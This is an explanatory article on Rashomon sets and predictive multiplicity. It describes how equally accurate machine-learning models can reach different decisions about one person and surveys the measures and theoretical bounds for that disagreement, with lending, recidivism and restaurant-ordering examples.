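# Rashomon sets: what disagreement among equally good models says about one person's decision

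## What a Rashomon set is and how one person's decision can depend on it

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best model available for the same task. These models can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because its model classifies the applicant as likely to default, while another model, equally accurate on the bank's records, classifies her as likely to repay. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a case like this to explain why an applicant may have grounds to question how objective the refusal was.

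Equally accurate models can disagree because they make mistakes. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes some errors, other models can in principle spread those errors over different people. If two models each misjudge 20 of 100 past applicants, and no applicant is misjudged by both, the models disagree about 40 people but are equally accurate.

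### Data, scores and loss

For each past borrower, a bank's records contain some features (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label for the outcome (repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm uses part of these records, the training data, to pick a model. The bank sets the rest aside as test data, because a model can fit the quirks of its training data and then do worse on new people.

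Many models give each person a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the decision depends on whether that score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, an applicant who scores 0.71 gets the loan and one who scores 0.69 does not, so a small change to the model can reverse the decision for someone near the threshold.

Loss measures how badly a model's predictions match the outcomes. The simplest loss is the error rate, the share of people for whom the prediction is wrong. The model class is the family of models the algorithm can pick from, such as linear models, which add up weighted features, or decision trees, which follow a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

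### The definition and the choices inside it

Let H be the model class, L(h) the loss of a model h, and h₀ a reference model, usually the best one that the developer has found. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

The set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most ε higher than the reference model's. For example, if L is the error rate, ε is 0.01 and the reference model has an error rate of 20 percent, the set contains every model in the class with an error rate of 21 percent or less, including any that beat the reference model. A person's decision is robust at that tolerance if all of these models agree on it, and contested otherwise. Both labels depend on every term in the formula, and researchers choose those terms differently.

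The model class can be narrow or very wide. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) allows it to mix forms, for example all linear models together with all small decision trees. If the reference model is fixed, widening the class can only add members to the set. A refusal that all small trees agree on may therefore become contested once linear models are included. If the reference is instead the best model in the class, widening the class can also remove members, because a new best model raises the standard that the others must meet.

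Whether two models count as equally good depends on the loss used to compare them. If a borrower repaid, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 have the same effect on the error rate, because both are on the correct side of the threshold. The logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is about 0.34 for a score of 0.71 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. Algorithms often minimise a smooth loss like this one because the error rate is harder to optimise. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, warn that counting conflicting predictions among models that do well on such a substitute loss can overstate or understate the conflicts among models with a near-optimal error rate.

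Lenders and courts may also care which mistakes a model makes. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) predict reoffending among people leaving Catalan prisons. They use a balanced error rate, which gives mistakes about people who reoffended the same overall weight as mistakes about people who did not. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) propose that two models should count as interchangeable only if they are close on every measure in the developer's selection criteria, which might include fairness as well as accuracy, so the set can only stay the same or shrink as measures are added.

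Papers also differ on whose outcomes enter the loss. Marx and colleagues use the training data, as do Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Frohnapfel and colleagues use test data, as does *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026). *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses a separate validation set to estimate the loss in the whole population. A bank would like to know that population loss, since its future applicants are not in its records. Fisher and colleagues define a population version of the set and treat the version computed from a sample as an estimate of it. A model may enter the sample version by overfitting, and a model that is good in the population may be left out because the sample happened to contain people on whom it errs.

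In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) build the Rashomon set on training data, because the developer faces the arbitrary choice between models during training. They count disagreements on test data, because the model affects people only after deployment.

Semenova and colleagues use the model with the lowest training loss as the reference. Fisher and colleagues prefer a reference that the analyst fixes in advance, which simplifies the theory. One of their examples is a flowchart that a hospital emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries. No reference in the class can have a lower loss than the best model, so at a given tolerance the set around any reference contains the set around the best model. Suppose the bank's old scorecard is wrong about 24 percent of people and the best model is wrong about 20 percent. With ε at 0.01, the scorecard's set admits models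 with error rates up to 25 percent, and it may leave many more decisions contested than the best model's set, which stops at 21 percent. A rejected applicant who points to a rival model from the larger set has a weaker case, because that model may be as good as the scorecard but clearly worse than the best model.

### How wide the tolerance should be

Raising ε never removes a model from the set, so a contested decision stays contested, but a robust one may become contested. An ε of zero would limit the set to models with equally low training error, but Marx and colleagues typically use a positive value because the model with the lowest training error may not be the best one in use. On 1,000 applicants, an error rate of 20 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, and a half-point lead over a rival could easily vanish among the next 1,000. Marx and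 colleagues argue that ruling out the rival over such a small difference would not be defensible.

Their rule is to make ε large enough that the set is likely to contain the model that will perform best in deployment. To apply it, a developer estimates how much performance on new data may differ from performance on the records. The developer can do this by bootstrapping, which refits the model on random resamples of the records, or by cross-validation, which holds back a different part of the records each time. Another option is a theoretical bound on the gap between training error and true error. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) similarly sets the cut-off at the upper end of a confidence interval around the lowest loss on the sample.

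The rule leaves room for judgement, since "likely" could mean 80 percent or 99. Caution also has a drawback, because the models agree on less as the tolerance rises. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), which deals with explanations of predictions, recommends a tolerance high enough to reveal what the data leave open but low enough that the models still agree on something. In practice, the values vary widely. Marx and colleagues report their main results at one percentage point of error, whereas Frohnapfel and colleagues use ten points in their experiments. A reported share of contested decisions therefore means little without the tolerance used to calculate it.

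Papers also differ in what they mean by ε. Some, including *Data as a Lever*, use it for the highest loss a model may have, rather than the excess over a reference model's loss. The difference matters when the data change. If the cut-off moves with the best achievable loss, noisier tasks tend to show more disagreement among good models. Under a fixed cut-off, noisier data push some models over the limit, so the set shrinks and disagreement can fall. Ganesh and colleagues prove a version of this second result for two datasets that differ in a single record, assuming that one of the two differing records is harder than the other for all the good models. They regard the fixed cut-off as right for comparing ways to prepare data for one task, since what counts as a good loan model should not depend on how the data were cleaned.

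### One hundred people and four best models

Marx and colleagues constructed a small example in which models conflict severely even at a tolerance of zero. Its 100 data points can be thought of as people, with 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. People with exactly one of the features have a positive label, and people with both or neither have a negative one. The model class consists of linear classifiers, each of which draws a straight line across the plane and predicts "positive" on one side and "negative" on the other.

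| Profile (x₁, x₂) | People | True label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

The four profiles are the corners of a square, with the positive labels on one diagonal and the negative labels on the other. No straight line separates the two diagonals, so every linear classifier gets at least one profile wrong, and the lowest error rate it can reach is 25 percent. All four models in the table reach that rate, and each misclassifies a different profile.

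Model a is wrong about the 25 people at (1, 1), and model b is wrong about the 25 people at (1, 0). They agree on everyone else, so they differ on 50 people. Every other pair also differs on 50, because no two of the models share a mistake. For each of the 100 people, one of the four models contradicts the other three. If "positive" means "will repay", an applicant with profile (1, 1) gets a loan only under model a. A bank that deploys model a can prove that no linear model has a lower error rate on these records, but the same is true of model b, which would reverse half of the bank's decisions. As Marx and colleagues note, expected performance on new cases can't break the tie, because the four models perform equally well.

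The example also shows how much the result depends on the model class. A decision tree that splits first on x₁ and then on x₂ can classify all 100 people correctly. If the class includes such trees and one of them is the reference model, any tolerance below 0.25 excludes the linear models, and no conflict about these people remains. In real records, however, people with identical features often have different outcomes, and no model that uses only those features can be right about all of them.

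Equally accurate models that disagree are easy to find in such records too. Marx and colleagues used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They fitted the linear model with the lowest possible training error, 32.7 percent, and its test error was 33.4 percent. This model predicts that a certain person will be rearrested, but a second linear model with the same error rates to one decimal place predicts that the person will not be. The two models also weigh the features differently. Being 25 or younger, for example, adds 0.5 points to the first model's score and 10.3 points to the second's.

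### From conflicting explanations to conflicting predictions

By the 1980s, statisticians had noted that several models can fit the same dataset about equally well. Breiman (2001) took the name "Rashomon" for this from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident.

Breiman was worried about explanations. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets of five, and many of the resulting equations will usually have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who wants to know which variables matter therefore gets three different answers. Breiman reported the same effect in decision trees and neural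 networks. Removing a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from different random starting weights ended in 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that an analyst in this position cannot determine which model generated the data.

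Fisher and colleagues formalized the effect as a set of models defined by a reference model and a tolerance. To bound explanations, they compute the lowest and highest degree to which any model in the set relies on a given variable. If even the lowest is large, the variable matters in every good model. Their method also works for other numbers computed from a model, and one of their examples is the prediction for a single profile of features. The lowest and highest such predictions in the set form the prediction range for a person with that profile.

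Marx and colleagues made predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give conflicting predictions, their main subject. They had in mind lending and recidivism prediction, where a model's output is a decision about somebody or feeds directly into one. Models can also conflict only in their explanations. Two models may rely on different features and still agree about everyone in the data, so a rejected applicant would get the same refusal from either, but for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. With predictive multiplicity, the refusal itself depends on the model. In their review, Ganesh and colleagues found that 35 percent of the papers on the Rashomon effect in machine learning deal with predictive multiplicity. These papers use various names for the underlying set, including "ε-level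 set" and "set of good models".

### Choosing another model or drawing other data

So far the records have stayed fixed and only the model has varied, but the records could also have come out differently. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying defaults one time in five, and the bank's records show only one outcome for each past borrower. With different luck, the same borrowers would have left different labels, and the same algorithm would have produced a different model. George, Needell and Ustun call this effect observational multiplicity in their 2025 paper of the same name. In their illustration, three linear classifiers, each fitted to a different draw of labels for the same points, disagree about four of the points.

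A Rashomon set groups models by their loss on one dataset, regardless of the procedure that produced them. Observational multiplicity concerns the models that one procedure could produce from different possible datasets, whatever their loss. The two groups can differ. In the illustration by George and colleagues, one procedure produced three classifiers, any of which the developer could have ended up with, but the training loss varies so much from draw to draw that a set defined by loss might leave some of them out. Even if a bank always runs the same deterministic algorithm, its decisions still depend partly on chance because the data do. The distinction also matters for responsibility, because a developer chooses among the models in a Rashomon set, but nobody controls whether past borrowers happened to repay.

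Some cases fall in between, because developers also make choices about data. In an income-prediction task with missing values, Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the method of filling the gaps moved multiplicity from 14 to 24 percent. Each method produces a slightly different dataset and therefore a different Rashomon set. The data vary here because of a decision that the developer could explain or reconsider.

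Researchers also vary the data to find more members of the set. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data. Half of their points lay in a region where both labels were equally common, so good models should split evenly on them, and the other half were easy to classify. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample of 8,000 points, varying only the settings and the random seed, and kept those within the tolerance. These trees made similar predictions even in the mixed region, so the experiment greatly underestimated the conflict there. Training each tree on a fresh sample revealed the true pattern of conflict. Resampling from the original 8,000 points came close, even with only 200 trees.

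An audit that retrains on one fixed sample can thus make a contested decision look robust. The weakness lies in the search, not the definition, because the full set of trees for that task includes some that label the whole mixed region positive and some that label it negative. Both kinds are right about 75 percent of the time, well within the ten-point tolerance, but retraining on a single sample failed to reach them. The same experiment illustrates why a tolerance of zero is risky. Half of the labels were effectively coin flips, so no model can expect to be right more than about 75 percent of the time. The reference model scored 78.2 percent on the test data, and about three points of that were luck.

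## Measuring how far equally good models disagree about one person

For a contested decision, researchers separately measure how far apart the models' scores are, how many models produce each outcome, and how much accuracy the bank would lose by switching to a model that gives the opposite decision. These measures can differ on which of two people's cases is less settled.

### The range of scores

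Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, record the lowest and the highest score that any good model gives a person. If h(x) is the score that model h gives someone with features x, the prediction range at tolerance ε is

V(x) = [min h(x), max h(x)], where h runs over all models in R(ε)

Suppose the scores for one applicant run from 0.62 to 0.74 and the bank lends at 0.70 and above. Her decision is contested because the lowest score would lead to a refusal and the highest to a loan. Another applicant's range, from 0.72 to 0.95, is almost twice as wide, yet every score in it leads to a loan. Whether a decision is contested therefore depends on where the range lies relative to the threshold, not only on its width. Some values within a range may not occur. If the class contains only a few small trees, perhaps no good model gives the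 first applicant a score of 0.68.

Models that agree on every yes-or-no answer can still give one person very different scores. Watson-Daniels and colleagues constructed a dataset of 400 points, half of them positive, and fitted two linear models of nearly equal quality, with average logistic losses of 0.41 and 0.42. The models are also about equally good at ranking positive cases above negative ones. They classify all the points identically, but one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40 percent. A lender that accepts or refuses applicants at a cut-off of 50 percent would treat this person the same way under both models, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk would not. If the first lender lowered its cut-off to 30 percent, it would accept this person under one model and refuse them under the other.

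### Counting the models on each side

The conflict ratio is the share of models that take the minority side. If n₁ models in the set predict "yes" for a person and n₀ predict "no", it is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ratio runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act requires reporting how reliable a system is for an individual person, and they propose the ratio as a way to do this. The formula does not use the true outcome, so a bank can compute the ratio for a new applicant before anyone knows whether she will repay.

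Self-consistency is the chance that two different models, drawn at random, give the person the same prediction. A set of K models contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and n₀ × n₁ of those pairs disagree, so

SC(x) = 1 − 2n₀n₁ / (K(K − 1))

If ten models split 7 to 3 on an applicant, the conflict ratio is 0.3. Of the 45 pairs of models, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree and 24 agree, so self-consistency is 24/45, or about 0.53. The table compares this case with other splits.

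| Split among ten models | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency, ten models | Self-consistency, very large set with the same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Within a set of a given size, the two measures always put people in the same order. A conflict ratio of 0.3 means that three models in ten differ from the majority. A self-consistency of 0.53 means that two banks that each picked a different one of the ten models at random would make the same decision about the applicant about half the time. Self-consistency also depends slightly on the size of the set, because a model cannot be paired with itself, so a value from ten models is not directly comparable with one from a thousand.

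Neither number shows which side the bank's model is on. The four linear models in the previous section split 3 to 1 on everyone, so each person has a conflict ratio of 0.25 and a self-consistency of 0.5. But only model a approves applicants with profile (1, 1), while model a and two others approve those with profile (1, 0). A rejected applicant would rather know what share of the good models would have approved her, which could be a quarter or three quarters when the conflict ratio is 0.25.

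In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) originally defined self-consistency for the models that one training procedure produces from different samples of the data, whatever their loss, rather than for a Rashomon set. They derived it from statistical variance, which measures how much predictions differ from one trained model to another, and removed the part of the formula that depends on how heavily each kind of mistake counts. To illustrate, they trained 100 logistic regression models on resampled COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another. Singh and Castillo extended the measure to any finite set of models, including models from a Rashomon set.

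Cooper and colleagues point out that models can agree perfectly about a person and all be wrong. The measure does not depend on the recorded outcome, which they consider arguably an advantage where those records reflect past discrimination.

### How the count affects the result

Suppose the seven models in the majority are all the same decision tree, which the developer trained seven times with different random seeds and identical results. If a researcher counts that tree once, the other three models become the majority, and the conflict ratio falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

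There are infinitely many linear models, so they can't be counted one by one. Each of the models a to d stands for all the lines that classify the four profiles in the same way. The conflict ratio of 0.25 comes from weighting these four patterns equally, and a different weighting of the lines could give a different ratio. Cooper and colleagues take the weights from the training procedure, so self-consistency is the chance that two runs of the bank's own procedure would agree about the applicant. For a Rashomon set, the researcher has to supply the weights through the way they assemble the models, often without saying so.

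Frohnapfel and colleagues showed on artificial data that retraining on one fixed sample hides conflict, and they found the same pattern in real data. They built sets of decision trees that predict whether a person in a large US survey has a job. People's conflict ratios were similar across the sets trained on resampled, slightly noisy or entirely fresh data, but fewer people received conflicting predictions from the set trained on one fixed sample. A conflict ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher describes how they obtained the models.

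The prediction range does not depend on how many models make each prediction. If one model in a million refuses a loan that all the others approve, the applicant's conflict ratio is 0.000001 and her self-consistency is 0.999998, so her case looks settled by both measures. Her decision is still contested, and the low end of her prediction range is below the threshold. An applicant needs only one such model to show that an equally good model would have decided differently, but a bank that wants to know whether its decision was typical needs the share of good models that agree with it.

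The two kinds of measure also respond differently when a search finds more good models, which can widen the prediction range but never narrow it, and can either raise or lower a conflict ratio. For example, if ten more models approve the person, a split of 7 to 3 becomes 17 to 3 and the ratio halves to 0.15. So if a researcher has found only some of the good models, the prediction range is either correct or too narrow, while the conflict ratio may be too high or too low. Marx and colleagues therefore advise that such a partial search can detect conflicting predictions but should not be used to certify that there are none.

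### Rashomon capacity

*Rashomon Capacity* measures disagreement using channel capacity, a quantity from information theory for the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the line's input is a model and its output is an outcome for the applicant. Suppose someone secretly picks one of the good models and then draws an outcome at random, using the probability that this model gives the applicant. If the model's probability of repayment is 0.8, the draw comes out as "repays" four times in five. An observer sees only the outcome and tries to work out which model was picked. If all the models give the applicant the same probability, the observer learns nothing from the outcome. If one model gives her a repayment probability of 1 and another gives her 0, the outcome shows which of the two was picked and carries one bit of information.

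The formula is

C(x) = max over weights w, min over q, of Σ w(h) · KL(h(x) ‖ q)

In this formula, h(x) is the list of probabilities that model h gives the possible outcomes, and the weights w add up to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one list of probabilities is from another. The inner step finds the list q that is closest on average to the models' lists. The outer step chooses the weights that make the models' average distance from q as large as possible, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. Rashomon capacity is 2 to the power C. It ranges from 1, when all models give identical probabilities, to the number of possible outcomes, when every outcome has some model that is certain of it.

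Take two models that score an applicant at 0.2 and 0.8. By symmetry, the weights are one half each and the centre is 0.5. The divergence of either model from the centre is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

For scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation gives about 0.03 bits. The gap between the scores is three times as wide in the first case, but the information is almost ten times as large. On the final scale from 1 to 2, the first case comes to 1.21 and this one to 1.02.

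These values look small for the disagreements they describe. Even scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give a capacity of only 1.44. *Rashomon Capacity* suggests that a value above 1.1 may already reflect a significant difference in scores. Capacity also depends on where the gap lies. Scores of 0 and 0.2 are as far apart as 0.4 and 0.6 but give about 0.11 bits instead of 0.03, because a score of 0 rules out repayment, so a single "repays" must have come from the other model.

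A Rashomon set may contain infinitely many models, but the paper proves that for any one person a small number of them is enough to give the full capacity. That number is at most the number of possible outcomes. A loan has two outcomes, repayment and default, so an applicant's capacity depends only on the models that give her the lowest and highest scores. Every other score lies between those two and doesn't add to the spread. The two models may differ from one applicant to another, and the bank still has to find them.

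The measure is more useful when there are three or more outcomes, because a single range can no longer describe the disagreement. Suppose model A gives classes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0, and model B gives them 0.51, 0.49 and 0. The capacity is close to 1 because the scores are nearly the same. If we keep only each model's most likely class, the prediction is class 2 for model A and class 1 for model B. The capacity of these predictions is exactly 2, which shows that the models disagree over two of the three classes.

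According to *Rashomon Capacity*, vote counts exaggerate disagreement when a tiny difference in score flips the decision. That is a fair description of the models, but if the bank's threshold is 0.70, an applicant who scores 0.69 under one model and 0.71 under another gets the loan only if the bank uses the second model. Her capacity is barely above 1. An applicant with scores of 0.1 and 0.6 has a much higher capacity, yet both models refuse her. The paper recommends measuring and reporting disagreement in both scores and decisions.

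### How much accuracy a reversal costs

All the measures so far require a tolerance before anyone can compute them. Reversal tolerance works the other way round and gives the tolerance at which a particular decision first becomes contested. With h(x) now standing for the yes-or-no decision, it is

t(x) = min{L(h) : h ∈ H, h(x) ≠ h₀(x)} − L(h₀)

Marx and colleagues compute the first term by fitting a new model for each person. This model makes as few mistakes as possible on the whole dataset while giving that person the opposite answer to the reference model. Its error rate minus the reference model's is the person's reversal tolerance. If the reference model has an error rate of 20 percent and the best model that approves a rejected applicant has 20.4 percent, her reversal tolerance is 0.4 percentage points. Her refusal is contested if models may have up to one point more error than the reference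 model, and robust if they may have only 0.3 points more. Another applicant, whose approval would require a model with 23 percent error, has a reversal tolerance of three points and a much weaker objection to the refusal.

In the example of four linear models, the reversal tolerance is zero for all 100 people. In the COMPAS data, a model with the same error rate to one decimal place reversed one person's prediction, so that person's reversal tolerance is below a tenth of a percentage point.

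Reversal tolerance and the conflict ratio can rank two people in opposite orders. Suppose that, at a tolerance of one point, only one good model in a million reverses Anna's decision, but that model is exactly as accurate as the reference. Forty percent of the good models reverse Ben's decision, but each is at least 0.9 points less accurate than the reference. Ben's decision is far less settled when measured by the conflict ratio, but Anna's is less settled when measured by reversal tolerance, because a developer could have reversed hers without losing accuracy.

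The measure is uninformative if the model class is too flexible. *Rashomon Capacity* gives the example of 1,000 people and a class so large that, for each person, it contains a model that is wrong about that person and right about everyone else. The best model makes no mistakes, and reversing any one decision adds one mistake, which raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. Everyone then has the same tiny reversal tolerance, regardless of their features. A low value is informative only if the class prevents models from making arbitrary exceptions for individuals. Linear models and small trees largely prevent this, since changing the answer for one person usually changes it for similar people too.

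Marx and colleagues hold the decision fixed and look for the best model that contradicts it. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, also let the decision vary and look for the one that holds up across the largest possible Rashomon set.

The main example is a restaurant in Stuttgart deciding how much chicken to order for a given day. A decision tree sorts past days into groups by weekday, month, weather and similar features. The restaurant finds the new day's group and calculates what an order would have cost on average over the past days in it, counting 3 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over. An order is acceptable if this average stays within a target. Several trees fit the records about equally well, but they group the new day with different past days, so an order may meet the target under one tree and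 miss it under another.

For an order z, Bonasera and Pisinger define the breakdown threshold as the smallest excess loss at which some tree makes the order miss its target:

b(z) = min{L(T) − L(T₀) : z misses the target under tree T}

Here T₀ is the best tree. The threshold closely resembles reversal tolerance, but it concerns a missed target instead of a reversed prediction. The method then chooses the order with the highest threshold.

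For 8 June 2015, the best tree recommends an order of 32 units. The method raises it to about 36.2. This increases the average cost under the best tree by 6 percent and the breakdown threshold by 21 percent, to about 0.0192. Since the best tree's loss is about 0.123, the new order meets its target under every tree whose loss is less than roughly 16 percent above the best. No order can have a higher breakdown threshold for this target, because at that threshold the set includes a tree that groups the day with past days on which even the cheapest order would have cost 18.40 on average, above the target of 18.07.

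Over 153 later days, the new orders tolerated 17.55 percent more excess loss on average than the best tree's orders. This threshold rose on 71 percent of the days and stayed the same on the others. The average cost of the most expensive tenth of days fell by 8.3 percent, but the overall average cost did not change significantly. The test used recorded weather instead of forecasts, so the restaurant would have needed to know the day's actual weather when ordering.

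The guarantee applies only to the records Bonasera and Pisinger used and to trees with at most three levels of questions and at least 20 past days in each group. They leave open when it would also hold for new data. A lender that can only approve or refuse a loan has less to adjust than someone deciding how much chicken to order, but a lender that can also vary the amount of the loan could look for the most robust amount in the same way.

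### Measures for a whole population

Marx and colleagues use two measures to summarise disagreement across a dataset of n people. In the formulas, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Ambiguity(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy(ε) = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one good model reverses. Marx and colleagues argue that these people should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest their predictions. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions the bank could change by switching to another good model. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity allows a different model for each person, while discrepancy requires the same one for everyone, so ambiguity is always at least as large.

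The gap between ambiguity and discrepancy varies widely. In the example of four linear models, ambiguity is 100 percent and discrepancy is 50 percent. In the example of 1,000 people and the very flexible class, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, ambiguity is also 100 percent, but discrepancy is 0.1 percent because each rival model changes only one decision. High ambiguity therefore does not mean that switching to another model would change most people's decisions.

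A developer who has computed everyone's reversal tolerance can find ambiguity without fitting any more models. Ambiguity at any ε is the share of people whose reversal tolerance is at most ε. Marx and colleagues use this to plot ambiguity against every possible ε, so readers can see how much the result depends on the value chosen.

A person counts towards ambiguity even if only one model disagrees, so Frohnapfel and colleagues propose δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. At δ = 0 it equals ordinary ambiguity. In the example of four linear models, where everyone's conflict ratio is 0.25, δ-ambiguity is 100 percent for δ = 0.2 and zero for δ = 0.3. This sudden drop is a reason to report several levels of δ. The measure also depends on how the researcher counts the models, because it is built from conflict ratios.

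Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to scores. They also use the letter δ, but for a difference in score. A prediction conflicts with the reference model's if the two scores differ by at least δ. For the person with risks of 9.3 and 40 percent, the predictions conflict at a δ of 30 percentage points, even though both models give the same yes-or-no answer. The right δ depends on the use, since a difference of five points may matter for a medical treatment but not for a loan.

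An average over the population can hide the people about whom models disagree most. *Rashomon Capacity* therefore reports the average capacity among the top 1 percent and the top 5 percent of people. Cooper and colleagues plot the share of people at or below each level of self-consistency, with a separate curve for each demographic group. They compare two groups by measuring the area between their curves. The area is zero if self-consistency has the same distribution in both groups, and it grows as decisions about one group become more arbitrary than decisions about the other.

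## What theory guarantees about the spread of predictions

A bank needs only its model's error rate and the tolerance to calculate the maximum number of decisions that could change if it switched to another good model, and the minimum average agreement among several good models. Neither limit applies to a particular applicant. A limit for one person requires a restricted model class. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the range of predictions for that person.

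### How many decisions another model could change

If two models give an applicant different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong about her. Everyone on whom the models disagree therefore counts as an error for one model or the other, so the share of such people cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model in the Rashomon set has an error rate of at most L(h₀) + ε, which gives

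Discrepancy(ε) ≤ L(h₀) + (L(h₀) + ε) = 2L(h₀) + ε

Marx and colleagues prove an upper bound on the share of predictions that can change when another model in the set replaces the reference model. With a reference error of 30 percent and a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound is 61 percent. With a reference error of 5 percent and the same tolerance, it is 11 percent. Because a less accurate reference model allows more predictions to change, they advise measuring multiplicity against the best model available.

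Error rates alone cannot give a lower limit, because some sets reach this one. The four linear models described earlier, each with 25 percent error, differ on 50 percent of people, exactly the bound at a tolerance of zero, because no two of them share a mistake. In general,

share on whom two models disagree = L(h₀) + L(h) − 2 × (share on whom both are wrong)

If two models each have 30 percent error and are both wrong about the same 20 percent of people, they disagree about only another 20 percent. The bound applies to two fixed models. A separate theorem shows how a developer can use a large disagreement between two models' scores to improve at least one of them.

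Ambiguity has no comparable limit, because different rivals can reverse different people's decisions. At an error rate of 30 percent, three rivals can together reverse everyone's decision. All three can be right about the 30 percent of people the reference model gets wrong, and their own errors, 30 percent each, can together cover the remaining 70 percent.

### How often many models must agree

Singh and Castillo derive a lower bound on self-consistency, averaged over everyone in a dataset. If r of K models are wrong about a given person, r(K − r) pairs disagree, and the formula for self-consistency becomes

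1 − r(K − r) / (K(K − 1)/2)

The average of r over all people is μ = K × L̄, where L̄ is the models' average error rate. The average number of disagreeing pairs is then Kμ minus the average of r². Disagreement is therefore greatest when the average of r² is smallest, which happens when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible. If μ is 3, the worst case is that exactly three models misjudge each person. If μ is 3.4, it is that three models misjudge 60 percent of people and four misjudge the rest. With f for the fractional part of μ, the bound is

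average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

For ten models with an average error of 30 percent, μ is 3 and f is 0. In the worst case, the models split 7 to 3 on everyone, so average self-consistency is at least 0.53, the value given earlier for that split. As the number of models grows, the bound approaches 1 − 2L̄(1 − L̄), which is 0.58 at the same error rate. For two models, the bound is 1 − 2L̄, which restates the limit on disagreement between two models.

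| Average error rate | Lowest average self-consistency, 2 models | 10 models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 20 percent | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 30 percent | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The bound applies to any finite set of models. For members of a Rashomon set, a developer can substitute L(h₀) + ε for the average error and get a guarantee before training any of them, as long as that sum is below 50 percent. Singh and Castillo also apply the formula within subgroups, using the models' error rate for each group. If ten models are wrong about 10 percent of homeowners and 30 percent of renters, the guarantee is 0.80 for homeowners but only 0.53 for renters. Real models may agree far more than the bound guarantees, as Singh and Castillo found in their prison data.

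Average self-consistency can be high even when the models split evenly on some people. Ten models with 30 percent error could all be correct for the same 40 percent of people and split 5 to 5 on everyone else. Average self-consistency would be about 0.67, well above the bound, but 60 percent of people would have a self-consistency of 0.44, the lowest possible with ten models.

### Why accuracy alone cannot settle one person's case

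Take the reference model and change its answer for one of the n people in the records. The error rate rises by at most 1/n, and it falls if the reference model was wrong about that person. If the class contains every possible model, it contains an altered copy like this for each person, so everyone's decision is contested once ε reaches 1/n. (If several people have identical features, the copy must change the answer for all of them, and the cost rises accordingly.)

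The earlier example of 1,000 people, where reversing each decision raises measured loss by 0.1 percentage points, is one such case. With 100,000 people, a tolerance of 0.001 points is enough to allow any one reversal, so collecting more data does not prevent it. At the common tolerance of one point, a single model could reverse the decisions of any 1,000 of those 100,000 people. A new applicant's decision is even less constrained. If nobody in the records shares her exact features, a model can give her either answer without changing its measured loss.

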